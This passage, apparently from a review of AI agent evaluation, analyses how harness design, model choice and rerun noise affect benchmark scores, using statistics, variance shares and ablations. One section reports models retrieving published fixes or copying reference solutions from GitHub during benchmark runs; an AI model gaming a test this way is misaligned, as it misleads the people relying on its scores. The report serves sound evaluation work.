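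GPT-4 Turbo solved 54 of 300 tasks in SWE-agent and eight from a single prompt, a ratio of 6.75. The standard error of the ratio's logarithm is √(1/54 + 1/8 − 2/300) = 0.37, and e^(1.96 × 0.37) is about 2.1, so the 95% interval runs from 3.3 to 14. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 1/8 term, which reflects the baseline's eight successes. Even if the system had solved every task, the interval would still extend about a factor of two in each direction.

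| Comparison for GPT-4 Turbo | Solved by baseline | Factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent against one prompt, 300 tasks | 8 | 6.75 | 3.3–14 |
| SWE-agent against one prompt, 2,294 tasks | 30 | 9.5 | 6.6–14 |
| SWE-agent against a plain loop, 300 tasks | 33 | 1.6 | 1.1–2.4 |

The difference in points is much less sensitive to a low baseline than the ratio is. For the first row, the difference is 15.3 points, with an interval from 10.6 to 20.0. The formula treats the two scores as unrelated samples because the totals don't show which tasks both sides solved. Comparing the results task by task would narrow the interval for the first row's ratio a little, to about 3.6 to 13 if SWE-agent solved all eight of the baseline's tasks.

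### Differences in cost

Tokens per solved task is also a ratio, and a bootstrap over tasks can give an interval for it. Vats and Golev used one to compare three harnesses on 50 tasks, with one run each. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, the Goose harness used about 28,000 tokens per solved task (95% interval 21,000 to 40,000), and OpenCode used 1.15 million (733,000 to 1.84 million). Their pass rates were 48% and 50%, but even the nearest ends of the two token intervals differ by a factor of 18, too large a gap for chance to explain.

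Different ways of counting tokens might explain much of the gap. Vats and Golev used the total that Goose reported, which works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. A harness that resends the conversation at every turn should use far more. In Liu and Han's measurements with GLM-5.3-Flash, the average input per step was at least 35,000 tokens in every harness. Vats and Golev list accounting differences among the likely reasons for the gap.

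Liu and Han avoided this problem by pricing each kind of token at the vendor's rate, and they found smaller differences. With GLM-5.3-Flash, an attempt in the most expensive harness cost 3.2 times as much as in the cheapest in the first run and 4.0 times as much in the second. A solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with intervals that didn't overlap. The extra spending produced no detectable gain in successes. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost per attempt was under 10%.

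Token use depends on what the harness sends at each step and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, OpenCode sends 7,000, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens, because it took 141 steps per task to Claude Code's 104 and never shortened its history.

### Errors that a rerun repeats

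Reruns reveal only random variation. A flaw in the test environment, such as too little memory or an open network connection, affects every run in much the same way, so more runs make the result look more precise without correcting the error.

The early runs that Liu and Han discarded show how large such an error can be. The DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 71% of their attempts, but the Claude models did so in only 4 of 445. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts that retrieved the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. Any comparison of these models with Claude would have partly measured how readily they looked up the answer.

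*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repair of that benchmark, reports the same problem. One frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those tasks with GitHub blocked. The 114 lost successes are 16% of the benchmark's 731 tasks, slightly more than OpenCode's 14-point lead with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Dan and colleagues now let the agent connect only to the model's server, and they grade its patch in a fresh copy of the environment.

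## Dividing the score between model, harness and their fit

Reruns show how much of a score is luck. The rest depends on the model, the harness and how well the two fit together, and published estimates of their relative importance differ widely. In one experiment on software bugs, the variance in scores between harnesses was about eight times the variance between models. In a much bigger experiment on 54 benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was five times the gap between the best and worst harness. Most of this disagreement comes from which models and harnesses the researchers chose to test.

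### A grid of models and harnesses

To separate the parts, testers run every model in every harness on the same tasks, preferably more than once. *MedicalHarness* gives a clean way to divide the results. If y is the score of model m in harness h on run r, then

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε.

- μ is the average of all the scores.
- αₘ is the *model effect*, the model's average over all harnesses minus μ.
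- βₕ is the *harness effect*, the harness's average over all models minus μ.
- γₘₕ is the *interaction*, the amount by which a pairing does better or worse than its model and harness effects predict.
- ε is *rerun variation*, the difference between one run and the average for its pairing.

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the harness card, ran such a grid on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per pairing. Their minimal harness keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one shortens the history, offers fewer tools and retries failed calls. The full one also checks its own work, raises an alarm when actions repeat and can return to an earlier state. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

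| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Kimi K2.6 in the improved harness, for example, breaks down as

59.0 = 58.1 − 0.9 − 0.1 + 1.9.

Kimi scores 0.9 points below the overall average and the improved harness scores 0.1 below it, but together they score 1.9 points higher than adding those two differences would give.

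Each part's share is the sum of its squared effects over all the cells of the grid, divided by the total variation. When every cell has the same number of runs, the sums for the separate parts add up exactly to that total. For the nine averages above, the sums are 150.1 for the harness (88% of the variation between cells), 16.3 for the interaction (9%) and 5.1 for the model (3%). Counting the two runs of each pairing separately adds 1% for rerun variation and lowers the harness's share to 87%.

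Zhang and colleagues summarise the same grid with a ratio of two variances. The variance of a model's score across harnesses averages 18.5 squared points, and the variance across models within a harness averages 2.4, which gives a ratio of 7.8. Both averages include the interaction between model and harness, which makes up three quarters of the smaller one. With the interaction removed, the variance due to harnesses is about 30 times the variance due to models.

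### Three models picked for their similarity

Zhang and colleagues use the grid to support their Binding Constraint Thesis, which holds that on long tasks, and among leading models of comparable strength, the choice of harness often matters at least as much as the choice of model. Their argument comes from control theory. The harness supplies the model's entire input, including anything carried over from earlier steps. Whether an agent detects and corrects an error therefore depends on the feedback the harness provides, and a better model can't make up for missing feedback.

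The grid is a weak test of the thesis because the researchers picked three models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6). Such models will usually have similar scores on another set of coding tasks, so the model's share was bound to be small.

If Kimi had scored 20 points lower in all three harnesses in the table, the model's share would rise from 3% to 85% and the harness's share would fall from 88% to 14%. The shares would change this much even though each harness would still add the same number of points to each model.

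Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that their thesis covers only comparable models, so it wouldn't apply to a much weaker Kimi. They also say that a grid of comparable models would refute the thesis if the model mattered more than the harness. But they concede that "comparable" has no agreed definition, and that the leaderboard scores they relied on themselves depend on harnesses. The more alike models must be to count as comparable, the harder it is to refute the thesis by experiment.

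The minimal first harness is a less serious problem. Without it, the choice of harness still accounts for 71% of the variation, the interaction for 25% and the model for 4%. But the remaining two harnesses differ by only 5 points on average, compared with 10 between the minimal and full harnesses.

All nine scores are also low. The best is 65.5%, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model, solved at least 66.6% of Liu and Han's larger set in each of three ordinary harnesses. Zhang and colleagues allowed 50 steps per task and 4,096 tokens per response, which probably lowered all three models' scores. If so, a harness that saves steps would look more useful than it would under normal limits.

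The two runs gave surprisingly similar results, with no pairing differing by more than one task. If reruns changed 13% of outcomes, as they did on Liu and Han's hard tasks, two runs of 100 tasks would typically differ by about three, and it would be very unlikely for all nine pairings to differ by one at most. Noise of that size would be too small to account for the harness effect, but it would produce about as much variation as the model effects and the interaction.

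This also weakens the paper's evidence that harnesses change which model is best. Zhang and colleagues compare each pair of models across each pair of harnesses and find that the order reverses in six of nine cases. Six is the maximum with three models and three harnesses, because two models can't swap places between all three pairs of harnesses. But if the three models were equally good and luck alone decided their order in each harness, six reversals would still occur 47% of the time.

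### Grids with a wider range of models

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, with three attempts per task in each of two harnesses. Using a regression to adjust for benchmark difficulty, they estimated a gap of 0.451 between the best and worst models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

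The range for models is thus 5.2 times the range for harnesses. Variance grows with the square of such differences, so the variance due to models is very roughly 27 times the variance due to harnesses. This is nearly the reverse of the other grid, where the variance due to harnesses was about 30 times the variance due to models.

Much of the contrast comes from the choice of models, which includes small, cheap ones alongside the strongest. The experiment used only four harnesses, none of them deliberately bare. Each model ran only in Terminus-2 and in its own maker's harness, so Codex never ran a Claude model and Claude Code never ran a GPT model. The experiment therefore can't show the effect of pairing one company's model with a rival's harness. The best models also already score above 90% on 13 of the benchmarks, so a harness can add little to their scores there.

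A benchmark of professional work gives a similar result. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 1,000 tasks from 55 occupational fields, with help from over 250 industry experts. *Does the Harness Matter?* (Huang and Sun, 2026) reports that changing the model while keeping the OpenClaw harness fixed moved the score by up to 18.0 points, while changing the harness around a fixed model moved it by 5 to 6 points.

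The 18-point figure would have been lower with a shorter list of models. On the leaderboard for a later version of the exam, in Snorkel AI's *Knowledge Work*, the top four models pass between 42.6% and 45.9% of the tasks, while GPT-5.6 Luna, in fifteenth place, passes 5.7%. If changing the harness still changes the score by 5 points, that is more than the 3.3 points separating the top four, but small compared with the 40.2 points between Luna and the leader.

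#### Medical tasks and office work

*MedicalHarness* is the most carefully controlled of these experiments. It tests every pairing of five open models and five harnesses on 107 tasks, three times each, for 8,025 runs in total. The tasks involve clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and handling hospital paperwork in a browser. Averaged over these four kinds of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeat runs for 18%.

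Even the average of three runs contains some luck, so rerun noise inflates the other shares. With M models, H harnesses and R runs of each pairing, the interaction picks up an expected

(M − 1)(H − 1) / [MH(R − 1)]

times the rerun share. For this grid, that is 16/50 of 18%, or about 6 percentage points. So noise probably accounts for about half of the 12% attributed to interaction. On the clinical data tasks, where agents rarely succeeded, it could account for nearly all of it.

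The split also depends on the kind of task. On clinical calculations, the model accounts for 73% of the variation and the harness for 5%. On finding facts in patient histories, the figures are 47% and 25%. Using the same ratio as Zhang and colleagues, *MedicalHarness* finds that scores on patient histories varied 0.64 times as much across harnesses as across models. Counting only three of its five models, with no new runs, raises the ratio to 1.45 and makes the harness the more important factor.

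*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran the largest full grid, testing ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, such as repairing software and updating business records. An automatic grader gives partial credit for each finished part of a task. Applying the formulas to the published averages gives 51% for the model, 11% for the harness and 38% for the interaction. The study ran each task only once per pairing, so the 38% includes all the rerun noise.

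These shares depend heavily on two of the ten models. Qwen3.8-27B scored between 58.3 and 65.1 in five of the harnesses, but only 34.3 in Nanobot and 25.9 in Goose. Without this model, the interaction's share falls to 17% and the model's share rises to 71%. Gemma-4-31B was weak in every harness. Removing it too leaves eight models of similar strength, and the model's share drops to 31%.

| Experiment | Grid (models × harnesses) | Model | Harness | Interaction | Reruns |
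|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% |
| *MedicalHarness* | 5 × 5 | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Yao and colleagues, all models | 10 × 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% | In interaction |
| Yao and colleagues, without Qwen | 9 × 7 | 71% | 11% | 17% | In interaction |
| Yao and colleagues, without Qwen and Gemma | 8 × 7 | 31% | 28% | 41% | In interaction |

The 41% interaction in the last row may be mostly noise. Those eight models have similar scores, and if repeating a pairing typically shifted its average by 1.5 points, chance alone would produce about two thirds of the 41%.

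#### The list of harnesses matters too

Large harness effects tend to appear when one of the harnesses is unsuitable or incomplete. Zhang and colleagues cite results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ran models on a small selection of SWE-bench Verified tasks in SWE-agent and in a general-purpose harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose harness, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. SWE-agent was built for this kind of task, so the comparison measures how much a specialised coding harness adds over a general one.

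The differences are usually smaller among mature coding harnesses, as Liu and Han's three-way comparison showed. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the research institute imec, similarly found that the more popular harnesses affected success less than imec had expected. The combination of model and harness could still double the cost of a solved task, from $0.35 to $0.70.

*How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores, is one exception. It finds that picking the best harness raises scores about as much as picking the best model. This may be because command-line tasks leave more for a harness to do, or because the harnesses it compares are more varied.

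A share of variance therefore describes a particular list of models and harnesses, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for another. Zhang and colleagues say that their ratio isn't universal and that the field has no standard way to sample harnesses. The most useful grid for a buyer contains the models and harnesses they might use. If they have narrowed the choice to three leading models but are still considering a home-made harness, the harness will probably matter more. The model will probably matter more if they would use any popular harness but might save money with a small model.

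Points are also easier to use than shares. An 88% share for the harness could describe a difference of one point or of fifty, so it doesn't show whether the effect is large. A buyer needs to know that the full harness solved about 10 more tasks in every 100 than the minimal one, and that the best model averaged about 2 more than the worst.

### When a model and a harness don't fit

Some of the interaction between model and harness has identifiable causes. Qwen3.8-27B scored about 24 points lower in Goose than its own average and Goose's average would predict. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of these runs and found 69 calls to tools that didn't exist, nearly all of them attempts to read a file. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so models are meant to use the command line. Other models did so, but Qwen often failed to adapt.

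The missing tool can't explain the whole shortfall, because the invalid calls occurred on only 33 tasks. In other runs, Qwen made the important decisions but kept reconsidering details and never wrote the plan it needed to carry them out. In OpenCode, the same model wrote its plan, executed it and checked the result.

This example counts against part of the control-theory argument. Zhang and colleagues argue that the response to an error is a property of the harness and doesn't improve with a better model. In Goose, the same tool was missing for every model, and whether the agent recovered depended on the model.

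A model can do better in another company's harness than in its own maker's. In *MedicalHarness*, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B completed none of the browser tasks in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 26% in Claude Code. One harness clearly won in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type, this one and another in which Claude Code also ran GPT-OSS. In the other 18, the best harness led the second-best by so little that the choice of test tasks could explain the gap.

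Much of the harness's effect on scores in *MedicalHarness* came from whether the agent submitted an answer. On calculations and patient histories, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that a model answered in every harness, its scores mostly differed by only 2 to 6 points.

To test whether matching harnesses to models is worthwhile, Yao and colleagues chose the best harness for each model on some of their tasks and tested those choices on the rest. Compared with using a single harness for all ten models, matching raised the share of tasks with full credit by about 2.6 points. It changed the average score, which includes partial credit, by at most 0.14 points in either direction. Matching would therefore help a company slightly if it accepts only finished work, but would make almost no difference if it can use partial results.

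Harness rankings don't always carry over to new tasks either. *Agent = Model + Harness* describes an earlier version of *Harness-Bench* with 106 tasks, eight models and six harnesses, in which Nanobot scored 76.2 and OpenClaw 52.4. Greyling, who wrote the paper, concludes from this gap that the harness should be the main basis for comparison. In the later version, with different tasks and models, Nanobot came last with an average of 60.2 on the general tasks, and OpenClaw scored 66.1.

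### Do better models depend less on the harness?

A stronger model could plausibly gain either less or more from a harness. It can work around a clumsy tool, keep track of a long task and notice its own mistakes, so it should need less help. But a harness full of plans, reviews and procedures is only useful to a model that can follow them.

Before running the GAIA experiment, Starace registered a prediction that the harness would matter less for the three leading models than for weaker ones. The harness's effect varied between models by far more than chance would explain, but Starace rejected the prediction because the largest gap, the 28 points on the harder questions, was for Claude Opus 4.7.

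Starace regards the comparison between the other two harnesses as the clean test of structure, because ReAct had different tools. Both of these harnesses plan before acting. The table shows each model's gap in points, excluding attempts spoiled by the software fault.

| Model | All three harnesses, easier questions | All three harnesses, harder questions | Two planning harnesses only, harder questions |
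|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With the same tools, the gap almost disappears for Opus but stays at 26 points for Haiku, the weakest model. Haiku solved 51% of the harder questions when a reviewer could send its work back and 24% when it had to carry out a plan written in advance. This column fits the original prediction better than its rejection, although Gemini's 11-point gap doesn't fit a simple trend. The safest conclusion from Starace's data is that the weakest model was the most sensitive to structure, and that ReAct's different tools may explain why the strongest model seemed the most sensitive.

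The 28-point gap also occurred in an experiment where the model mattered far more than the harness overall. Applying the formulas to all attempts on the harder questions, with failures counted as wrong, gives 89% for the model, 4% for the harness and 7% for the interaction. People can therefore make the harness look important or unimportant by choosing whether to quote the largest gap within one model or these shares.

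#### Two opposite correlations

The grid in *Harness-Bench* supports two conclusions, depending on how one measures success. For each model, Yao and colleagues calculated how widely its average score varied across the seven harnesses. Better models' scores varied less, with a rank correlation of −0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average and a standard deviation of 1.9 points, while Qwen3.8-27B had the lowest average and a standard deviation of 14.6.

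The same calculation for the share of tasks with full credit gives a correlation of about +0.39, so models that finished more tasks tended to vary more. GLM-5.3, which finished the largest share of tasks on average, ranged from 22.3% in Codex to 35.8% in OpenCode. With only ten models, a correlation of 0.39 could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that stronger models vary less.

Arithmetic may explain part of the contradiction. A harness that multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount changes the score most when the score is near 50%. The models' average scores ran from 53 to 71, so the better models were farther from 50 and their scores had less room to vary. Average full-credit rates ran from 23% to 29%, so on that measure the better models were closer to 50% and had more room to vary. This would produce correlations with opposite signs even if each harness multiplied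 every model's odds by the same amount. The effect is much too weak to explain Qwen's collapse in two harnesses, which was a failure of fit.

The same caution applies to the proposed 45% threshold above which teams of agents stop helping. A smaller gain in points for a stronger model doesn't by itself show that the extra structure has become less useful.

#### Help that a weak model can use

*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a harness that helped a weaker model more than a stronger one. The harness divides a long task into parts, checks each part against a stated requirement and makes a new plan when a check fails. On 11 computer game tasks, switching from an existing harness to this one raised Claude Opus 4.7's average score from 0.72 to 0.82. The weaker model's average rose from 0.45 to 0.74, slightly above Opus's score in the existing harness.

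The weaker model used nearly four times as many tokens in the new harness as in the old one, while Opus used 44% fewer. *LongHorizon-Harness* attributes this to the checks, which the stronger model usually passed sooner, while the weaker one had to repeat more of its work. So a harness can partly replace a better model, but the cost of the extra attempts may cancel the savings from using a cheaper one. The exact sizes of the gains are uncertain because there were only 11 tasks.

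Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, found the opposite pattern with a different kind of help. They wrote a governance framework, a set of rules for how agents should plan, check their work and leave certain decisions to people. They condensed it into a procedure of about 5,200 characters and put it at the start of each task in a healthcare administration benchmark.

The full procedure did not reliably help weaker open models. In one set of 20 tasks, the average partial score fell from 0.43 to 0.39. A single sentence telling the model to reread everything it had saved raised the score to 0.59 and the number of completed tasks from two to four.

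Some leading models did benefit from the full procedure. On 25 tasks that involved requesting an insurer's approval for treatment, Claude Opus 4.8 went from 24% to 40%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each went from 12% to 32%. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained almost nothing, and on another kind of task the procedure made Gemini worse. Johnson and Naimi conclude that a model needs spare capacity to benefit from elaborate rules. Opus gained only four tasks, and they ran each task once, so the results don't firmly establish this. But the idea is plausible, because a long procedure takes up the model's attention, and a model already struggling with the task has little to spare.

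The two results are compatible because the harnesses require different abilities from the model. *LongHorizon-Harness* runs the checks and repeats failed work itself, so a weak model can benefit without being good at planning. The governance procedure is text that the model has to remember and apply. Haiku's results on GAIA fit this explanation, since it did much worse when it had to follow a long plan than when a reviewer told it what to fix.

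Current evidence suggests that strong models are less likely to fail badly in an awkward harness, but they may still gain from a good one. Testers can't infer how a new model responds to a harness from results with an older or weaker model, so they have to test the new model in that harness.

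## Finding which component produced the gain and whether it carries over

A grid of models and harnesses measures each harness as a whole, but a harness combines tools, plans, checks and rules for shortening the history. A developer who wants to improve or copy a harness needs to know which of these parts produce the gain. They also need to know whether the gain carries over to other tasks and models, because a harness can score well just by suiting one benchmark.

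### Three ways to divide the credit

Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks in a plain loop, 55% with better tools, 44% with a checking step and 70% with both. The total gain is 30 percentage points.

When *adding one component at a time* to the baseline, tools add 55 − 40 = 15 points and checking adds 44 − 40 = 4. Together, these account for only 19 of the 30 points gained.

Removing one component at a time from the full system attributes 70 − 44 = 26 points to tools and 70 − 55 = 15 to checking. These add up to 41 points, which is more than the total gain.

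Both totals are off by 11 points because the components work better together. Checking adds 4 points without the tools and 15 with them, perhaps because the model needs the tools to fix the errors that checking finds. Adding components one at a time leaves out this 11-point joint effect, and removing them one at a time counts it twice.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, averages over all the orders in which the components could have arrived. Tools add 15 points if they come first and 26 if they come second, so they get 20.5. Checking adds 4 or 15, so it gets 9.5, and the two shares sum to exactly 30. In general, component i gets the average over all orders of

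v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S),

where S is the set of components that came before i and v is the score with a given set.

| Method | Useful for deciding | Configurations to test, n components | With n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | What to build first | n + 1 | 11 |
| Remove one | What to delete from a finished system | n + 1 | 11 |
| Shapley value | How to share out the whole gain | 2ⁿ | 1,024 |

With many components, a tester can estimate the Shapley value from a random sample of orders. Twenty orders of ten components require testing at most 182 configurations. But the Shapley value divides credit among the components and doesn't predict what any single change will do. In the example, no single change moves the score by 20.5 points.

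### Components that need each other

*Harness^2* (2026) shows the same double counting. Its automatically improved harness raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on office, coding and web tasks from 72.4 to 80.8, a gain of 8.4 points. Removing the harness's skills, scripts and prompts one group at a time lowered the score by 5.3, 3.7 and 1.5 points, or 10.5 in total. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a ledger by itself left a small model's score within noise of the bare model's, so a tester who added one component at a time would have discarded it. But together with a file of lessons, the ledger raised the score by 0.076 on the development tasks and 0.092 on held-out ones.

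Components can also interfere with each other. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite its own harness over ten rounds, then put parts of the new harness into the original one at a time. The new tools, the long-term memory and the code that controls execution each helped on their own, while the new system prompt alone lowered the score. On the 30 hardest tasks, the complete new harness scored 53.3%, slightly below Codex at 56.7%, but the original harness with only the new memory beat Codex. Each task is worth 3.3 points, so the evidence for interference is weak.

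Many studies add components in only one order. In the Minecraft experiment, Zhou and colleagues always added the hints first, which gained Gemini 3 Pro 26.5 points, and the experimenting sub-agent second, which gained it 11.5. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the first is what the hints add to the baseline and the second is what the full system would lose without the sub-agent.

The missing configuration is the sub-agent without hints. If Gemini had scored 30% in that configuration, the Shapley values would be about 30 points for the hints and 8 for the sub-agent; at 45%, they would be about 23 and 15. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the effects overlap and call them marginal contributions.

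The sub-agent also combines more than one component. It can't work without the shared notebook it uses to pass findings to the main agent, and the format of the notes affected the score. The full system scored 58.0% with free-form summaries and 64.0% with a template for stating a claim, its evidence, its limits and an example. More than half of the 11.5 points credited to experimenting therefore depended on how the sub-agent wrote up its results.

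### Making room in the model's input

In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with a fixed basic loop and three parts that vary: how it shortens the history, whether the model keeps a written plan, and whether the model has ready-made tools or only a command line. They ran four open models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 in 176 settings.

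Shortening the history had the largest effect, but only when the model's *context window*, the maximum length of its input, was small. The table shows the average gain in points over a harness that never shortens anything.

| Context window | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 32k tokens | 35.7 | 9.5 |
| 64k | 15.9 | 7.5 |
| 96k | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| 128k | 2.7 | 2.8 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the amplification factor falls from 4.6 with a 32k context window to 1.06 with a 128k window. When the history was not shortened, a run ended as soon as the history filled the window, which happened in 79% of runs at 32k and 9% at 128k. At 32k without shortening, the largest Nemotron-3 model solved only 6.4% of the tasks, fewer than the smallest one (9.4%).

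The harness had two main ways to save space. It could replace old tool results with short stubs, or have the model summarise its oldest steps. Averaging the four models' published scores at 32k gives 10.0% with neither, 44.9% with stubs, 46.3% with summaries and 45.7% with both. (The last setting also let models recall deleted results, which they rarely did and which made no difference to accuracy.)

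Here the simple methods err in the opposite direction from the worked example. Adding the two techniques one at a time gives a total gain of 71 points, about twice the real gain of 36. Removing them one at a time gives a total of almost nothing, because either technique alone produces nearly the whole gain. A developer who trusted the removal tests might delete both and lose all 36 points. The Shapley values, about 17 and 19, avoid that mistake but don't show that one technique is enough.

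*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a package of similar measures in an even smaller context window. The package cuts old tool results, the oldest most severely, warns the model when it keeps repeating a failing command, and corrects or blocks a few troublesome commands. The control keeps the whole history and stops when the window is full. Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B once in each condition on each of 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

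| Context window | Solved by control | Solved with package | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 1.67 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 1.14 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 0.99 |

In the smallest window, 34 tasks succeeded only with the package and five only without it, too large a difference to be explained by chance. The control lost 59 tasks when it had a small window instead of a large one, and the package recovered about half of them, although Lewis ran the three windows at different times. The package also used twice as many input tokens as the control, mostly because the control's runs ended early.

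Lewis then tried the package unchanged on three other models in the smallest window. Devstral went from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54 and Nemotron from 16 to 25, so the gain carries over between models when the window is small. Lewis didn't test the parts separately, but the shortening probably produced most of the gain, since stubs alone had such a large effect in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

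### Plans and tools

Fan and colleagues tested plans and tools by removing each from the full harness, with a 128k context window. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Model | Full harness | Without a plan | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 | 13.6 | 10.2 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 | 67.8 | 69.4 |
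| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 45.4 |

The weakest model needed both the plan and the ready-made tools. Without a plan, 69% of its runs ended before it had edited any file, compared with 28% with one. Without the tools, it often called them anyway, and on Terminal-Bench 66% of its runs ended after such calls. Removing the plan lowered its score by 11.6 points, and removing the tools lowered it by 15.0. These losses add up to more than its full score of 25.2%, so the two effects can't be additive. Fan and colleagues didn't run the harness with both removed, which would have shown how much the effects overlap.

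The largest Nemotron model scored 3.6 points higher with the command line alone, at less than half the cost per task. Mistral-Medium-3.5 is nearly as strong, but it scored 23 points lower on SWE-bench without the tools. On Terminal-Bench, where most of the work happens on a command line, it scored about 7 points higher without them, though that difference wasn't significant. General ability therefore doesn't determine which tools a model needs.

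A component can also be worth keeping even if it doesn't raise the success rate. Planning made no significant difference to the two strongest models' scores on SWE-bench, but it cut their costs by about 30% because they spent fewer steps rechecking finished repairs.

### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Developers keep adding components to a harness, so its release history records one order in which they were added. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, running each twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with the same model.

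The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, with no significant trend over time (rank correlation 0.21, p = 0.23). One of the earliest releases scored highest. Average token use per task rose from 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the changes in pass rate to changes in the harness, because the two rounds of runs gave similar overall results. But two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which gives each release's average a standard error of about 2.5 points. Even if all 35 releases were equally good, the best and worst would typically score about 10 points apart. Some of the observed 16-point range probably reflects real differences between releases, but much of it could be luck. The experiment also allowed only ten minutes per task, which may have lowered the scores of later releases because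 they took more steps.

The increase in tokens is much clearer, and it sometimes happened within a day. Version 0.1.5, released a day after version 0.1.4, solved the same 26% of tasks but used 52% more tokens. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced the increase to two of the six changes in that release, a rewrite of the search tools and a new format for tool output. Separating the effects of those two changes would require building a version with only one of them.

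### A better system or a better test score

Some harnesses extend what a model can do, and others only raise its score on a particular test. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) calls these *compensation* and *contortion* and proposes telling them apart by testing the system with full support, damaged support and no support. Damaging the support could mean corrupting 30% of a database or cutting the context window to a fifth of its size. In an invented example, a compensating system scores 80%, 70% and 65% under the three conditions, while a contorted one scores 80%, 45% and 20%. The suggested cut-offs, a drop of under 20 points per step for compensation and over 30 for contortion, are also not based on data.

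Damaging the harness is a good test of how the system will cope when something breaks, but removing it completely is a weaker test of whether the gain is real. GPT-5-nano fixed 31% of bugs in mini-SWE-agent and none from a single prompt, which is the sort of collapse Reynolds associates with contortion. Yet the repairs it made in mini-SWE-agent passed the projects' tests, and a programmer without a computer would also struggle to fix bugs. Reynolds wants to know what the model can do by itself, while a buyer wants to know whether the system will work on other tasks.

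To answer the buyer's question, it is better to keep the harness the same and change the tasks, by renaming files, changing data formats or taking problems from a new source. A harness that relies on patterns specific to one benchmark will lose its advantage, while one that helps the model search, remember information or check its work should keep most of it.

A tester can also replace a component's content with filler. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) gave small models the intermediate answers to reasoning problems, then swapped those answers for uninformative text. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 12%, so the models were using the information, not just benefiting from a more structured prompt. The same control would work for a harness's memory or file of lessons.

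### The best of sixty harnesses

Luck inflates the best score among many harnesses by an amount that can be estimated. If all the harnesses are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of σ, the best of 20 will look about 1.9σ better than it is, and the best of 60 about 2.3σ. If each harness runs 89 tasks once, and reruns change 13% of outcomes, as on Liu and Han's hard tasks, σ is about 2.7 points. The best of 60 identical harnesses would then look about 6 points better than it is.

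Automatic optimisation makes such searches easy. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code write new harnesses after reading the code, scores and logs of all the earlier ones. A typical search tried about 60 harnesses. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, the winning harness scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two harnesses the search started from. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. Both gains are smaller than 6 points, so they could come from picking a harness that scored well by luck, unless repeated runs made each candidate's score more precise.

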